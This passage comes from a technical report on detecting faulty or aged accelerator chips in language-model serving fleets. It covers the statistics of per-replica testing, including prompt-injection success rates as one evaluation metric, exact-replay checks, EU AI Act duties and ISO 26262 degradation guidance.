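| One known replica, 0.01% against 0.02% | 0.01 | about 235,000 |

In the second row, an evaluation spreads its requests over the whole fleet, and only one in 1,000 reaches the faulty replica. This makes the difference in the average 1,000 times smaller, so detecting it takes almost a million times as many trials, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Routine evaluation of a large service therefore has practically no chance of detecting a single bad replica.

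Testing each replica separately is much more efficient. With 1,000 replicas, the operator needs a stricter criterion, because the usual 5 percent level would flag about 50 healthy ones. If the normal rate of 31 percent is well known, about 365 trials per replica keep the chance of any false alarm across the fleet at 5 percent. The total of 365,000 trials is still a lot of work to find one fault that affects one behaviour.

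With about 100 AgentDojo cases, 250 trials would mean running each case two or three times. Repeats of the same case are not fully independent, so the test probably needs more than 250 trials.

If deterministic software makes healthy replicas always give the same answer to the same case, the operator can compare two replicas case by case. About 65 cases would then be enough to detect a 12-point rise in successful prompt injections, provided the fault only turned failed injections into successful ones. But a single differing token would be enough to show that one of the replicas was faulty, so the operator would need the other cases only to find out whether the fault made the model easier to attack.

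### Tests for each chip and tests for each model

Each chip wears and fails separately, so hardware tests have to be run on individual chips. A behavioural evaluation applies more broadly, to a model running with particular software on a particular type of chip. Comparing outputs exactly can show whether the evaluation still holds on an aged chip. If a five-year-old chip returns the same bits as the new chips used in the evaluation, the results apply to the older chip too, and repeating the evaluation on it would add nothing.

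A practical schedule could look like this.

| Test | Unit | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin measurement | Each chip | At installation, then a few times a year |
| Diagnostic suite | Each chip | At installation and after an alarm |
| Checksums | Each chip | Continuously, on as many multiplications as the budget allows |
| Exact replay | Each replica | Continuously on a small sample of requests, and at length after an alarm |
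| Behavioural evaluation | Each model, software version and chip type | At release and whenever one of these changes |

A change in the arithmetic is a better reason to repeat a behavioural evaluation than the age of the chips, which is not a good reason by itself. Such changes include a shorter number format, a new kernel or a voltage policy that lets some timing errors through. With that kind of voltage policy, old and new chips would no longer match, so an exact comparison could not show that a result from new chips holds on old ones. The developer would have to evaluate the model on the most worn chips, or inject errors at the highest rate the policy allows.

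Operators could also run a safety evaluation on each faulty chip they find before repairing or discarding it. A few hundred trials per chip would show how the model had been behaving for that chip's users, and testing a few dozen such chips would show how often real faults change a model's behaviour. No operator has published results like these for a served language model.

### What laws and standards require

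The EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of certain products, to be appropriately accurate and robust and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the text mentions redundancy and backup plans as ways to achieve this.

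*Article 72* adds post-market monitoring, which requires a provider to actively collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, which could include a cloud company's hardware records. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The monitoring plan is part of the system's technical documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

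Neither article mentions transistor aging or requires tests on old chips. But on a plain reading, the duty to perform consistently applies whatever causes a decline, so a provider whose system became less accurate because of faulty chips could not rely on a score measured when the chips were new.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. A general-purpose language model falls under these two articles only when it is part of a high-risk system.

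#### Aging in cars

The car industry has dealt with hardware failure for longer. ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electronic systems, has included a part on semiconductors since 2018. According to ISO's technical report on vehicle electronics, such standards have "traditionally addressed degrading faults with avoidance measures and simplified assumptions of static behaviours". In other words, designers try to prevent wear from causing failures and then treat failure behaviour as constant. The report surveys ways to monitor degradation, including degradation from BTI and hot carriers, but it is guidance and does not require any particular sensor.

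It also distinguishes a degrading fault from normal degradation. A degrading fault is abnormal and gets worse until it can cause an error, like a thin wire that keeps thinning. Normal degradation may wear a part out after its expected lifespan, but ISO does not count it as a fault. Applied to AI chips, this would mean using the guardband and retirement date to handle ordinary BTI, and monitoring to catch growing local defects.

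For monitoring, ISO adds the time needed to detect a degrading fault to the time needed to respond, and compares the total with the time before the fault can cause an error. Suppose a sensor can detect a weak path 200 days before the path fails. An operator who takes monthly readings and needs a week to replace the chip would finish within about 38 days, well before the failure. If the path fails 20 days after it becomes detectable, monthly readings are too slow. AI operators could use the same calculation to decide how often to test.

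#### What system cards record

Published evaluations rarely contain enough detail to apply any of this. For example, the standard test configuration in Anthropic's recent, detailed system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does not specify the accelerator, so readers can't tell what type of chip ran the tests or how old it was. This one card does not establish what every developer records.

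### Is fleet screening enough?

There is a good case for evaluators leaving hardware to the operator. If about 0.2 percent of replicas have a faulty chip, even a serious fault on each of them barely changes an average score. A worn chip that still meets its timing gives exactly the same results as a new one. In documented incidents, faults in serving software have degraded far more answers than hardware faults have, so an evaluation team with limited time would probably gain more by checking production software. Screening also improves a fleet by removing bad chips. After Lei and colleagues deployed their detector, other methods found only one more faulty GPU.

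But that evidence comes from training, and an operator who relies on occasional diagnostics would miss many faulty inference servers. An effect that is small on average can still be serious for users whose requests keep going to the same faulty replica. Fleet averages are especially poor at revealing rare harmful behaviour, which safety evaluations often try to measure.

Screening could also fail when many chips change together. If a voltage-control error wore out a whole product line, comparing two old chips might reveal little, because both could have the same weak circuit. Measuring margins and comparing against a new or lightly used reference chip would be more useful. An error-tolerant voltage policy would cause a similar problem, since the operator would regard wrong results as normal.

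On current evidence, screening is enough to protect average capability scores if it runs continuously on the servers that answer requests. To support claims about rare behaviour or about every user's replica, the operator would also need to report how many chips it checks and what error rate the checks can rule out. Developers could use a few lines of a system card to report the chip type, the age range of the fleet, the software version and any policy that permits arithmetic errors. Replaying part of the evaluation on a random sample of production replicas would take more work, but it would directly test whether those replicas still compute what the evaluated chips computed.
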